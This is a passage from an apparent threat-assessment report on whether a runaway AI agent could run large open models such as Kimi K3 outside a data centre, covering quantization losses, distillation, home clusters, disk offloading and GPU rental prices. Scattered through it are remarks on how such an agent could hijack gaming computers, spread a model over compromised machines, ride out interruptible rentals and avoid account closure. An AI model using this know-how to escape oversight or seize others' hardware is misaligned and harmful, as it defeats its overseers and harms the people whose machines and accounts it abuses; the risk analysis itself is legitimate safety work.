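| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 16.1% | 60.8% | 2.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.9% | 72.7% | 76.3% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 76.4% | 79.2% | 2.9% | 70.7% |

GPTQ makes all three models unusable at two bits, while training restores much of their ability. With the largest model, the new training method scored ten points higher than the best earlier one, which reached 60.4%. Later work may improve on this.

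Still, two-bit quantization looks like a poor choice here. The 4-billion-parameter model at three bits scores 76.3% with about 1.5 GB of weights, while the 8-billion-parameter model at two bits scores 70.7% with about 2 GB. A user short of memory would do better to choose a smaller model, if a good one exists, than to compress a larger one this much.

K3 has 80 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. Larger models generally lose less at low precision, so K3 may tolerate it better than the table suggests.

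### Losses on long reasoning and agent work

The losses vary by task, which an average score doesn't show. With the new training, Qwen3-8B at two bits scored 93.5% on school mathematics, down from 95.7%. On AIME, an American mathematics competition that requires much longer reasoning, its score fell from 71.9% to 44.1%.

Compressed models also tend to write more before they answer. Lian and colleagues found that four-bit GPTQ lengthened the reasoning of the 4-billion-parameter model by 12% and that of the 30-billion-parameter model by 4%. At three bits, the increases were 49% and 19%, with more repetition and rechecking. Longer reasoning offsets part of the saving. On one set of problems, the 4-billion-parameter model took 285 seconds at full precision and 292 seconds at four bits, although the four-bit version should have produced each token 20–40% faster.

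In agent work, small errors can also accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of attempts. At 98.5% per step, that falls to 22%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the harm depends on how many mistakes an agent can make and still complete the task.

Jang and colleagues found that quantization can make a model call tools incorrectly more often while barely changing how many tasks it completes. They ran agents on τ²-bench, in which a model helps a simulated customer by calling software tools, and an attempt ends after ten failed calls. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, solved 66.7% of the telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at four. But the share of its calls that were to tools it didn't have nearly doubled, from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these calls were for actions only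 the customer could take, such as switching on aeroplane mode. The model made the same mistakes at 16 bits, but less often.

The score barely moved because the allowance of ten errors is generous. When the researchers recalculated the results with an allowance of two, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. An agent that must make payments and keep its accounts open may be allowed even fewer errors.

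That was the worst case, and only two of the ten combinations showed a significant rise in errors at four bits. Qwen-3.6-27B, which already rarely called missing tools, did no worse. Gemma's errors could also be reduced with a simple repair. After each failed call, the software resent the list of tools and prompted the model to correct the call. Wrong tool names fell to 2.9% of calls, and the four-bit model then scored 71.3%, higher than the original model without the repair.

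Results for programming agents are less informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared four models at 16 and four bits on competition problems and found no significant loss. The largest drop was from 13.9% to 10.7%, for a 32-billion-parameter model. With scores this low, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. It did detect changes in behaviour. Under one method, the smallest model stopped solving problems at the first attempt and solved more of them after running and revising its code.

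Agents seem to do much worse at three bits than at four. Lian and colleagues quantized two models with GPTQ and tested their tool use over several turns. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 52.1% to 50.9% at four bits and 31.4% at three, while the 30-billion-parameter model's fell from 55.9% to 54.1% and 47.3%. Better training would probably recover some of this loss, but for now four bits is the lowest precision that good evidence supports for agents.

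There is less evidence on long inputs. Nvidia's six tests of K3 included one that requires reasoning over long documents, and the score rose slightly, from 74.4% to 74.9%. In the telecom tasks, the four-bit model made about as many extra errors early in a conversation as late in it. Neither result suggests that length alone makes four-bit damage worse, and neither covers two- or three-bit models.

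### A model released at four bits has little left to save

At 16 bits, K3 would take up 5.6 TB. Moonshot AI's own format is already about 4 TB smaller, so a "4-bit version" saves no further space. On the company's discussion page for K3, a user who had written a hardware guide claimed that the weights were 16-bit and that a four-bit version would run on eight H100s, which have 640 GB between them. Another user pointed to the file sizes, and the first user corrected the guide.

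Storing K3's experts in two-bit codes would still shrink the model by 44%, from 1,560 GB to 880 GB. The experts take 1,446 GB at 4.25 bits per weight. With two-bit codes and the same scales, they would take 1,446 × 2.25 ÷ 4.25 = 766 GB. The other 114 GB is left unchanged because it holds the parts that every token uses, which are riskier to compress.

Published versions come close to that. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed copies of open models and software to run them, offers several in *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* (2026). It measured how often each copy and the full model rank the same next token first.

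| Version of K3 | Size | Same first choice as the full model |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,560 GB | – |
| 2-bit, larger | 861 GB | 90.4% |
| 2-bit, smaller | 711 GB | 84.1% |
| 1-bit | 594 GB | 78.9% |

Bit labels are approximate. *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), another "2-bit" version, averages 2.67 bits per weight and takes up 929 GB. Its maker doesn't own enough hardware to run it. The saving was similar for an earlier Moonshot model that was also released at about four bits per weight. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* lists it at 610 GB as released and 350 GB at two bits.

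The larger 2-bit version of K3 fits on four accelerators with 288 GB each, while the original needs eight. It also fits on a single server with eight H200s, which is too small for the original. QuantTrio ran its version, which averages 2.5 bits for the experts, on such a server and got 57 tokens per second for one user and 800 to 900 in total for 64 users. A server with enough ordinary memory can also hold K3, but runs it much more slowly. No gaming computer has nearly enough memory. For desktop use, Unsloth suggests Nvidia's DGX Station, or a Mac Studio linked to a second device with 128 GB.

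It is uncertain what these versions can still do. A different first choice of token is often harmless, since many sentences can continue in several good ways, but at 1-bit precision it happens for one token in five. QuantTrio says it has no benchmark results. Unsloth demonstrated its 1-bit version in *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* with a single prompt for an animation of a bursting aquarium, which shows little more than that the model still works.

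qtum's *Kimi K3 GGUF* has the most careful comparison. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, where lower is better and 1 is perfect. The full model scored 1.35, Unsloth's 1-bit version 1.88, and qtum's own slightly smaller one 1.92. An attempt to keep little more than the sign of each weight pushed perplexity to about 500,000. By qtum's account, about 1.6 bits per expert weight is the practical floor for compressing a finished model with current software.

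To shrink the model further, qtum deleted experts. K3's router distributes tokens very unevenly. In one layer, it sent 57,948 tokens to the busiest expert and 52 to the least busy. Removing the 64 least active of the 896 experts in each layer saved another 39 GB and raised perplexity to 1.96, an increase within the margin of error. But qtum chose which experts to remove by running a sample of code, English and Chinese through the model, so some of the deleted experts may matter for work that the sample didn't contain.

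Training K3 at two bits, as Zheng and colleagues did with small models, might preserve more of its ability, but it would be expensive. Standard training needs about 12 bytes of memory per parameter, or 34 TB for K3, which would take nearly 120 accelerators with 288 GB each. Few people outside large companies could do that, but it would only need to happen once, because everyone else could download the result.

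Even then, the 1-bit version of K3 might not be worth using. GLM 5.3 beat K3 on one demanding programming test, and at four bits it would take up less than two-thirds as much memory as K3 does at one bit.

### Distillation

Smaller models get part of their ability from larger ones through distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The simplest way is to collect text that the teacher has written and train the student to produce it. This requires only the teacher's answers, so it also works with closed models.

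A richer method compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. A common measure of the difference is:

loss = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. If the teacher gives two candidates 80% and 20% and the student gives them 40% and 60%, the loss is 0.33. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student learns how plausible each alternative was as well as which token the teacher picked, but this method requires probabilities that developers of closed models usually don't release. Zheng and colleagues used a variant of it, with the uncompressed model as teacher and its compressed copy as student.

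Researchers have distilled agents since at least 2023, when FireAct trained a 7-billion-parameter model on records of GPT-4 working through questions step by step. A model that small can't store all the knowledge of the larger model it is trained from, so it works best on narrow tasks.

### Training a fixed workflow into a small model

Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) took this further in May in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*. They drew three customer-service procedures as flowcharts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thousands of conversations following the different routes through them. They then trained small Qwen models on the conversations. The trained models needed only a one-sentence instruction, such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant".

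For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same tasks with the whole flowchart in its instructions. Another copy of Claude played the customer in 200 conversations per task, and Claude also graded the results on five criteria. The table gives the small models' scores as a percentage of Sonnet 4.5's, from the weakest criterion to the strongest.

| Task | Steps in the flowchart | Small model | Score relative to Claude | Failed conversations |
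|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 3 billion parameters | 82–102% | 5.5% |
| Zoom technical support | 14 | 8 billion | 87–97% | 11% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 8 billion | 92–98% | 9% |

Claude wrote the training conversations and marked the tests, so it might have favoured its own style. To check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mark everything again, and the scores were similar, at 83–99%.

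If an A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, costs $2.50 an hour and runs 64 conversations at once, the small model costs $0.23 per million tokens written, about 65 times less than Claude's $15. Claude also has to process the flowchart again at every turn. With that included, a whole conversation was 128 to 462 times cheaper with the small model. Preparing the small model cost $50 to $80.

The 65-fold figure depends on those 64 simultaneous conversations. A single agent would be limited by how fast the chip can read the weights. An A100 reads about 2 TB per second, and the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at 16 bits, so the agent could generate at most 125 tokens per second. At that speed, a million tokens would cost $5.56, less than a threefold saving. Quantizing the model to four bits would raise the limit to 500 tokens per second and the saving to about elevenfold.

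The quality may also fail to carry over to open-ended work, because the small models learned procedures that somebody had already written down and were tested on the same flowcharts. An agent that has to find customers or get round a blocked account has no flowchart to learn from. Changing a procedure means retraining the model, which takes three to four hours on one A100. The 8-billion-parameter models' lowest score was for accuracy on the Zoom task, which Dennis and colleagues attribute to limited knowledge of the world.

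The grading was lenient about facts too. In one travel conversation printed in the paper, the 3-billion-parameter model recommends Kyoto's Gion Festival "in late May/early June". The festival takes place in July, yet the conversation received full marks for task success.

However, plenty of paid work follows a script, and so do many kinds of fraud. An agent could rent a large model just long enough to write training conversations, then use a small model trained on them for the routine work, running it on a single cheap accelerator. It would still need the large model for anything the script didn't cover.

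## What consumer hardware can run, and how far behind it lags

A small model trained on a fixed procedure can run on almost any recent graphics card. An agent that must handle unexpected situations needs a larger model and so more memory, which became much more expensive during 2026. People who run large models at home mostly use the following hardware.

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Price in 2026 | Price per GB |
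|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | at least $5,000 | $156 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | $4,999 | $78 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card | 96 GB | 1,790 GB/s | $16,000 | $167 |
| Apple Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | about $16,000, now discontinued | $31 |
| Used DDR4 memory for an old server | 1,536 GB | up to 410 GB/s | about $21,600 | $14 |

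The prices exclude the computer that the two cards need and, in the last row, the rest of the server. Graphics memory is fast, but it costs five to twelve times as much per gigabyte as the memory in the last two rows.

### The memory shortage

Demand from AI data centres has caused a shortage of memory chips, which has raised prices for home buyers too. In August 2025, an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. By September 2026, the cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200, about 2.5 times Nvidia's list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). The American minimum is $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* mentions prices of $9,000.

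Cheaper cards have also risen in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) compared the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries and found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. In early November, Leong expected further increases of up to $500 (*GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, 2026). TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?* reported in October that the RTX 5090 was hard to find at any price, though Nvidia denied having discontinued it.

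Nvidia launched the DGX Spark in 2025 at $3,999 with 128 GB of memory. The cheapest Spark is now a 64 GB version, introduced in October 2026 with a starting price of $4,999, or 2.5 times the launch price per gigabyte. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, describes it as otherwise identical. Nvidia cut the memory because rising RAM prices made it hard to keep the machine anywhere near its launch price, according to Funk (2026) in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. Nvidia has also raised the price of the RTX Pro 6000 several times because of rising memory prices, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*.

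These prices are an obstacle for an agent, or a person helping one, that has to buy hardware. But an agent that breaks into someone's gaming computer can use its memory without paying, although the shortage does slow the growth in the number of such computers.

### One graphics card

A 32 GB card can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters at four bits. The weights take up about 17 GB, including the quantization scales, which leaves room for the KV cache. Dividing the card's memory bandwidth by 17 GB gives a ceiling of about 105 tokens per second, faster than people read. A small mixture-of-experts model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B with about 3 billion active parameters, can be several times faster.

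K3 is out of reach for such a card. Its weights alone would fill 49 of them, at a cost of at least $245,000.

The workstation card costs $16,000 and has three times the gaming card's memory at the same bandwidth. It can hold a model of about 120 billion parameters at four bits, which is less than a twentieth of K3's parameter count. An ordinary model of that size could generate at most 26 tokens per second on the card.

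### Desktops with large memories

In a DGX Spark or a Mac Studio, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, so nearly all of it can hold a model's weights. This memory is slower than a graphics card's, so these machines are best suited to mixture-of-experts models.

A forum post, *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on single Spark*, reports up to 51 tokens per second on one 128 GB Spark. The model uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters per token, or roughly 5.6 GB at four bits, so the simple ceiling is 49 tokens per second. The set-up slightly exceeded this by predicting two extra tokens at each step.

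A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory can hold much larger models. In one user's test published by oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, it ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 at an average of 3.3 bits per parameter. The model used 399 GB and generated 21 tokens per second, about a third of what the memory bandwidth would allow. With four simultaneous requests, total output rose only to 41 tokens per second, or about 10 per request. A home machine therefore gains much less from batching than a data-centre server does.

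The speed at which a model processes its prompt is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth, because the model can process many input tokens together. The programmer Simon Willison described an experiment by EXO, a developer of clustering software, that split the work between two machines. By EXO's figures, the Spark has almost four times the arithmetic speed of the M3 Ultra but a third of its memory bandwidth. EXO therefore had a Spark process the prompt and send the KV cache over a network cable to a Mac, which generated the reply.

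### Clusters of desktops

The Spark has a fast network port, which owners use to connect several machines and run models that don't fit on one. *DeepSeek v4 Flash (Aiden Recipe from Reddit)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, reports two Sparks running DeepSeek V4 Flash at 36 tokens per second. In another thread, *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, four Sparks ran GLM-5.2 at 20 to 22 tokens per second after the builder deleted 15% of the model's experts to make it fit. The builder called the set-up quite a hassle but said Claude did 90% of the work. Technical skill is therefore becoming less of a barrier for people, and presumably for agents.

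*Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster* describes the largest such cluster. Its builder combined eight Sparks with a brother's eight and ran K3 as Moonshot released it. The first test showed about 21 tokens per second, but this was inflated because the model was repeating itself, and a draft model predicts repeated text easily. Once this was fixed, the cluster generated about 15 tokens per second with little text in context and 8 to 9 with 64,000 tokens. The builder concluded that this was too slow for programming agents.

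Later software changes helped. An update in *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster* reports 21 tokens per second on a short prompt, 13 after 60,000 tokens and 11 after 120,000. At 120,000 tokens, the cluster took 170 seconds to read the text before it began writing. K3 scored 91 out of 100 on a test of tool use, with a median of 12 seconds per turn, and the builder now said it "started to be usable".

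The cluster draws about 2,000 watts, no more than an electric heater, so a household electricity supply can power it and the bill wouldn't attract attention. The purchase price is a larger obstacle. Before Nvidia's October announcement, a user on Moonshot AI's discussion page put the cost of 16 Sparks with network equipment at about $100,000.

Macs can also run Kimi K3. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a test in which Alex Ziskind, who reviews AI hardware, connected four 512 GB Mac Studios and ran a version of K3 compressed to 817 GB. The cluster processed input at 238 tokens per second and generated output at 14.7. It took about four hours to build a working web application, compared with 15 minutes for a cloud service using closed models.

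The four Macs cost about $64,000, and Apple has since stopped selling that model. In December 2025, Geerling tested a cluster that cost just under $40,000 and had three-quarters as much memory (*1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, 2025).

### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory

Offloading is a cheaper way to run a model that is too large for the graphics card, and it works best with mixture-of-experts models. The software puts the parts that every token uses on the graphics card and keeps the experts in the computer's ordinary memory. For each token, the main processor reads only the experts that the router chooses, does their calculations, and sends the result back to the card, which continues with the next layer.

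An old server is attractive for this because it has many slots for memory. A board with two AMD processors from about 2020 has 16 memory channels, and each can move 25.6 GB per second with fast DDR4. Together they can move about 410 GB per second. With all of K3's active parameters at four bits, or 52 GB per token, the ceiling would be:

410 ÷ 52 = 7.9 tokens per second

Moonshot's own files require reading 137 GB per token, which lowers the maximum speed to 3 tokens per second. Getting back to 8 or more requires compressing the 16-bit parts or moving them to a graphics card.

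A user on Moonshot AI's discussion page planned such a server with two old graphics cards and expected 3 to 6 tokens per second, but had not yet built it. The user assumed the server would read about 25 GB per token, which is correct for the chosen experts alone. The remaining 111 GB would fit in the 64 GB of graphics memory only if the user compressed it to about half its size.

Other users objected more to the prices. The plan allows $4,080 to $6,000 for 1.5 TB of used memory and up to $9,150 for the whole machine. One reply put 128 GB of used DDR4 at about $1,800, or $21,600 for 1.5 TB. Another put 32 GB of the newer DDR5 at $1,000 or more, or about $50,000 for 1.5 TB. At those prices, an old server is expensive, though still cheaper than 16 Sparks.

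Measured speeds are well below the ceilings set by memory bandwidth. *Qwen3.5-397B IQ4_NL Measured* reports an average of 22.5 tokens per second over 28 runs of a 397-billion-parameter model on a server with 768 GB of DDR5 and one RTX Pro 6000. The model uses 17 billion parameters per token, so the server could have reached about 64 tokens per second if memory bandwidth were the only limit. *Why DeepSeek-V3.2 Appears Slower Than Kimi-K2.5* reports 14 to 15 tokens per second for the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on a similar server. If K3 on the DDR4 server also reached a third of its ceiling, it would generate between two and three tokens per second.

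Reports from people who have run K3 this way fit that estimate. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a computer with 768 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 5090s, running a version of the model compressed to about two bits per weight. It generated about 4 tokens per second and processed prompts at 50 to 70. *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* describes a workstation with 512 GB of memory that reached only 0.23 tokens per second, probably because part of the model didn't fit and had to be read from disk.

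Smaller models do much better on old equipment. One person who replied to the DDR4 plan had built servers from used Intel parts for about $2,200 each. DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to two bits per weight, ran at 15 tokens per second on the processors alone and at more than 30 with two RTX 3090 graphics cards, released in 2020, added.

### Reading the experts from disk

A computer can also keep the experts on a solid-state drive, so it needs far less memory than the model's full size. Willison (2026) collected several examples in March 2026. One person ran the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in 48 GB of memory, and another ran it on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

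WASTE's developers explained on Hugging Face how they ran K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. They compressed the parts that every token uses to about 27 GB and kept them in memory, while the experts, at three bits, stayed on the drive. Each token needs 17 GB of expert weights, and the drive can deliver 12.8 GB per second, so reading alone takes about 1.3 seconds unless some of the experts are already in memory. Arithmetic takes most of the remaining time, and the laptop generated about one token every three seconds. With an external USB drive, each token took thirteen seconds.

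Long inputs are an even bigger problem, because the laptop read them at only 0.47 tokens per second. Processing the text in blocks avoids only some of the disk reads, since different tokens use different experts. A good laptop with a large drive can run K3, but too slowly to be much use for an agent.

### What these speeds mean for an agent

Agents read far more than they write. Suppose an agent opens a set of documents with 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, and then writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and commands. At the speeds above, K3 would take roughly this long:

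| Hardware | Reading 50,000 tokens | Writing 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 DGX Sparks | 1.2 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Four Mac Studios | 3.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| DDR5 computer with two RTX 5090s | 14 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Laptop with experts on disk | 30 hours | 1.7 hours |

The software can keep the KV cache between steps, so the agent reads only new text each time. Even so, a 100-step task with 2,000 new tokens to read and 500 to write at each step would take more than four hours on the DDR5 computer and about 70 minutes on the four Macs.

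A slow agent can still do harm, because it can work day and night without supervision. A contributor to the Spark thread made the same point about legitimate use, saying that long unsupervised jobs depend more on quality than speed. But a slow agent would do badly at anything with a time limit, such as a live conversation or a login that expires after a few minutes. It would also get little done in total. The four Macs can write at most 1.3 million tokens a day, and Moonshot would charge about $19 for that many.

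### Splitting a model over the internet

An agent that controlled many ordinary computers could try to spread one large model across them. Petals, a research project that began in 2022, showed that this works with a chain of volunteers' graphics cards. In its developers' tests, it generated about one token per second with BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and up to six with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

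K3 would need a much longer chain of computers, and the delays between them would keep it below one token per second. Faster home broadband would hardly help, because most of the delay comes from the distance between the computers and the number of them in the chain. K3 passes at least 7,168 numbers per token from layer to layer, or about 14 KB, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection sends in about a millisecond.

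Cutting each layer into slices, as the Spark cluster does, requires much faster connections. Its builder found that links of 100 gigabits per second, a thousand times faster than that broadband connection, were starting to hold back 16 machines in the same house. Hijacked home computers are therefore a poor substitute for a server for running one large model quickly. They suit an agent better if each computer runs its own small model, but how useful that is depends on how good small models are.

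### How far single-card models lag

Epoch AI addressed this in August 2025. It set the scores and release dates of open models that fit on one gaming card beside those of the leading closed models, and looked at how long the small models took to reach the same level. It used four measures:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions
- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects
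- the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests
- LMArena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one

Epoch concluded that one RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in December 2024, and the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 less than eight months later. On LMArena, Google's Gemma 3 27B passed the May 2024 version of GPT-4o after ten months.

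Epoch also warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In Epoch's data, Tencent's 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan-4B scored 61% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond in August 2025, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored ten months earlier. But on MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and Claude 77%. Tuning may not be the whole explanation, since a model that small can't store many facts.

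The four measures also consist mainly of questions and short conversations. They show little about whether a small model can work as an agent for hours, as mistakes accumulate. For a runaway agent, the lag is therefore probably longer than 6 to 12 months.

According to more recent figures from Mozilla, the best model that ran on a single GPU in September 2026 was 23 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that ran on one server was 10 points behind. If the single GPU was a data-centre chip, with several times the memory of a gaming card, the gap for home users was wider.

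### The gap for open models of any size

When size isn't limited, open models are much closer to the frontier. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the average gap is eight points, or four months. Epoch earlier estimated a gap of 5 to 22 months for open models of any size, so the gap seems to have narrowed, though the two estimates use different methods.

Mozilla reached a similar result with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can do. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that is about 12 hours. By Mozilla's calculation, open models reach a given length 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks longer by a factor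 of:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

An open model 4.4 months behind Opus 4.6 would therefore manage tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla found that the task length open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but that is doubtful because their developers have been copying methods already found by closed-model developers, sometimes by training on closed models' outputs, and copying gets harder as the gap narrows.

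The gap also depends on the task. K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for one of OpenAI's models. In professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time. The difference was largest in a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Agents depend heavily on long texts, so they could be further behind than the average suggests. Developers ran most of these tests on their own models. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every round of releases.

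The lag is four months for someone who can run a model like K3. Running such a model at home takes a cluster costing tens of thousands of dollars, and an agent using it would run much more slowly than in a data centre.

### Will today's frontier ability soon run at home?

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any ability that appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

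There is fairly good evidence that smaller models reach a given level of ability after a delay. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on GPQA Diamond. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33% with 14 billion parameters. The caution about benchmarks applies here too, but smaller models would still be catching up even if the true delay were two or three times as long.

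The gap to the frontier has been much more stable. In December 2024, the best single-card model in Epoch's data was 20 points behind the best closed model on the Intelligence Index. The gap was 16 points in August 2025, and Mozilla put it at 23 in September 2026. Home users hadn't caught up, but Artificial Analysis revised the index in the meantime, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the gap grew.

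Which of these facts matters more depends on the agent's goal. Breaking into a computer that nobody has updated since 2025 takes a fixed level of skill, and models that run on home hardware will reach that level if they haven't already. Earning money against competitors, or attacking a company that defends itself with the latest models, depends on relative ability, so an agent running on a gaming card would be at a lasting disadvantage.

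Epoch's conclusion also depends on a hardware price that is out of date. It described models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people. The card in its study cost less than $2,500, which was already too much for most of them, and the price has since at least doubled. To keep the cost the same for a new buyer, new models would have to provide the same ability with half the memory. Someone who bought the card in 2025 can run each better model that fits on it and pay only for electricity.

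## What rented hardware costs

A gaming card that costs $5,000 to buy rents for less than a dollar an hour. Renting also lets people use the data-centre accelerators that K3 needs, which few individuals could buy. But rents for those accelerators rose steeply in 2026, and the cost per token depends on how busy the renter can keep the machine.

### Where to rent

Outside the largest clouds, the usual suppliers are specialist GPU clouds, or neoclouds, which mainly rent out accelerators they own. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* lists prices from $0.43 an hour, with no contract and about 90 seconds of set-up. A whole physical server takes one to three days to set up. Customers can also order through a programming interface, so software could rent a machine without a person using the website.

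Marketplaces such as Vast.ai offer machines owned by other people and firms. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* lists prices for 98 kinds of chip on Vast.ai and RunPod, a similar service, in mid-November 2026. The cheapest cost less than three cents an hour. Supply is thin and prices jump. The lowest price for the GTX 1660, an old gaming card, rose more than twelvefold in a week.

There were also five offers for the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark, typically at $0.37 an hour. Renting 16 machines, the number that ran K3 at home, would cost about $6 an hour at that price, but five offers aren't enough to do so. Machines with different owners also wouldn't be connected by the fast cables that the home cluster needed.

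Sellers rent machines on three kinds of terms. Renters pay for on-demand machines by the hour and can stop at any time. Interruptible or "spot" machines cost less, but the seller can take them back at short notice. Reserved machines require a commitment of months or years, and the renter typically pays a quarter of the price in advance.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. In November, interruptible machines with the newest chips cost 46% less than the same provider's on-demand machines. The B300's median price was $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 reserved, but the two medians come from different groups of providers. A long commitment doesn't guarantee a discount. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure hardware for later.

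An agent could tolerate some interruptions. After each one, it would need to load K3's 1.56 TB of weights onto another server, which takes about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Each reload would cost around $14 in rent at the interruptible price, so an interruption every day or two would cancel little of the discount. A reserved contract suits a runaway agent less well, because it requires a large advance payment through one account, which the seller could close.

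Prices for the same chip vary widely. In early November, an hour on an H200 cost $2.09 from a small provider called Beam and $13.78 from Microsoft. For the older H100, *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) lists on-demand prices of $6.88 at Amazon, $6.98 at Microsoft and $10.92 at Google, while Sarı's median across all providers is $3.92. Some of the difference pays for better networks, support and reliability. But renting outside the major clouds is usually cheaper, so an agent would have no reason to choose them on price.

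The lowest prices are a poor guide to the cost of running a large model. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* showed a single AMD MI300X with 192 GB of memory at $0.50 an hour, about a sixth of the median. Even eight of them would have only 1,536 GB, slightly too little to hold K3's weights.

### Rents rose in 2026

Rents for older chips rose in late 2025 and early 2026, though most people in the industry had expected them to fall as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That was still below the late-2023 price of $2.65 to $3.30 given in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

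Rental prices for newer chips rose much more. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200's price in an index published by the data company Ornn rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in April. He also reported that the H200 rose from about $2.03 to $3.15 in the spring. The B200's index price later rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), so it almost quadrupled in nine months.

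By 28 November, the H200 cost $6.88 an hour, 14.7% more than a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B300 had fallen to $10.85 from about $11.50. EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind these prices, so comparing them with Ornn's may misstate the H200's rise since spring.

SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to demand from AI agents and open-weight models. Server makers also raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which limited supply.

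SemiAnalysis found that on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none, and some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters, which puts another party between the chip's owner and its user.

The newest chips are still hard to rent. In Sarı's November data, providers confirmed stock for only 10% of B300 listings and 15% of B200 listings, compared with 57% for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The real shares may be higher because listings with unknown stock count as unconfirmed. An agent trying to start many copies of K3 might therefore be limited by the supply of servers rather than by money.

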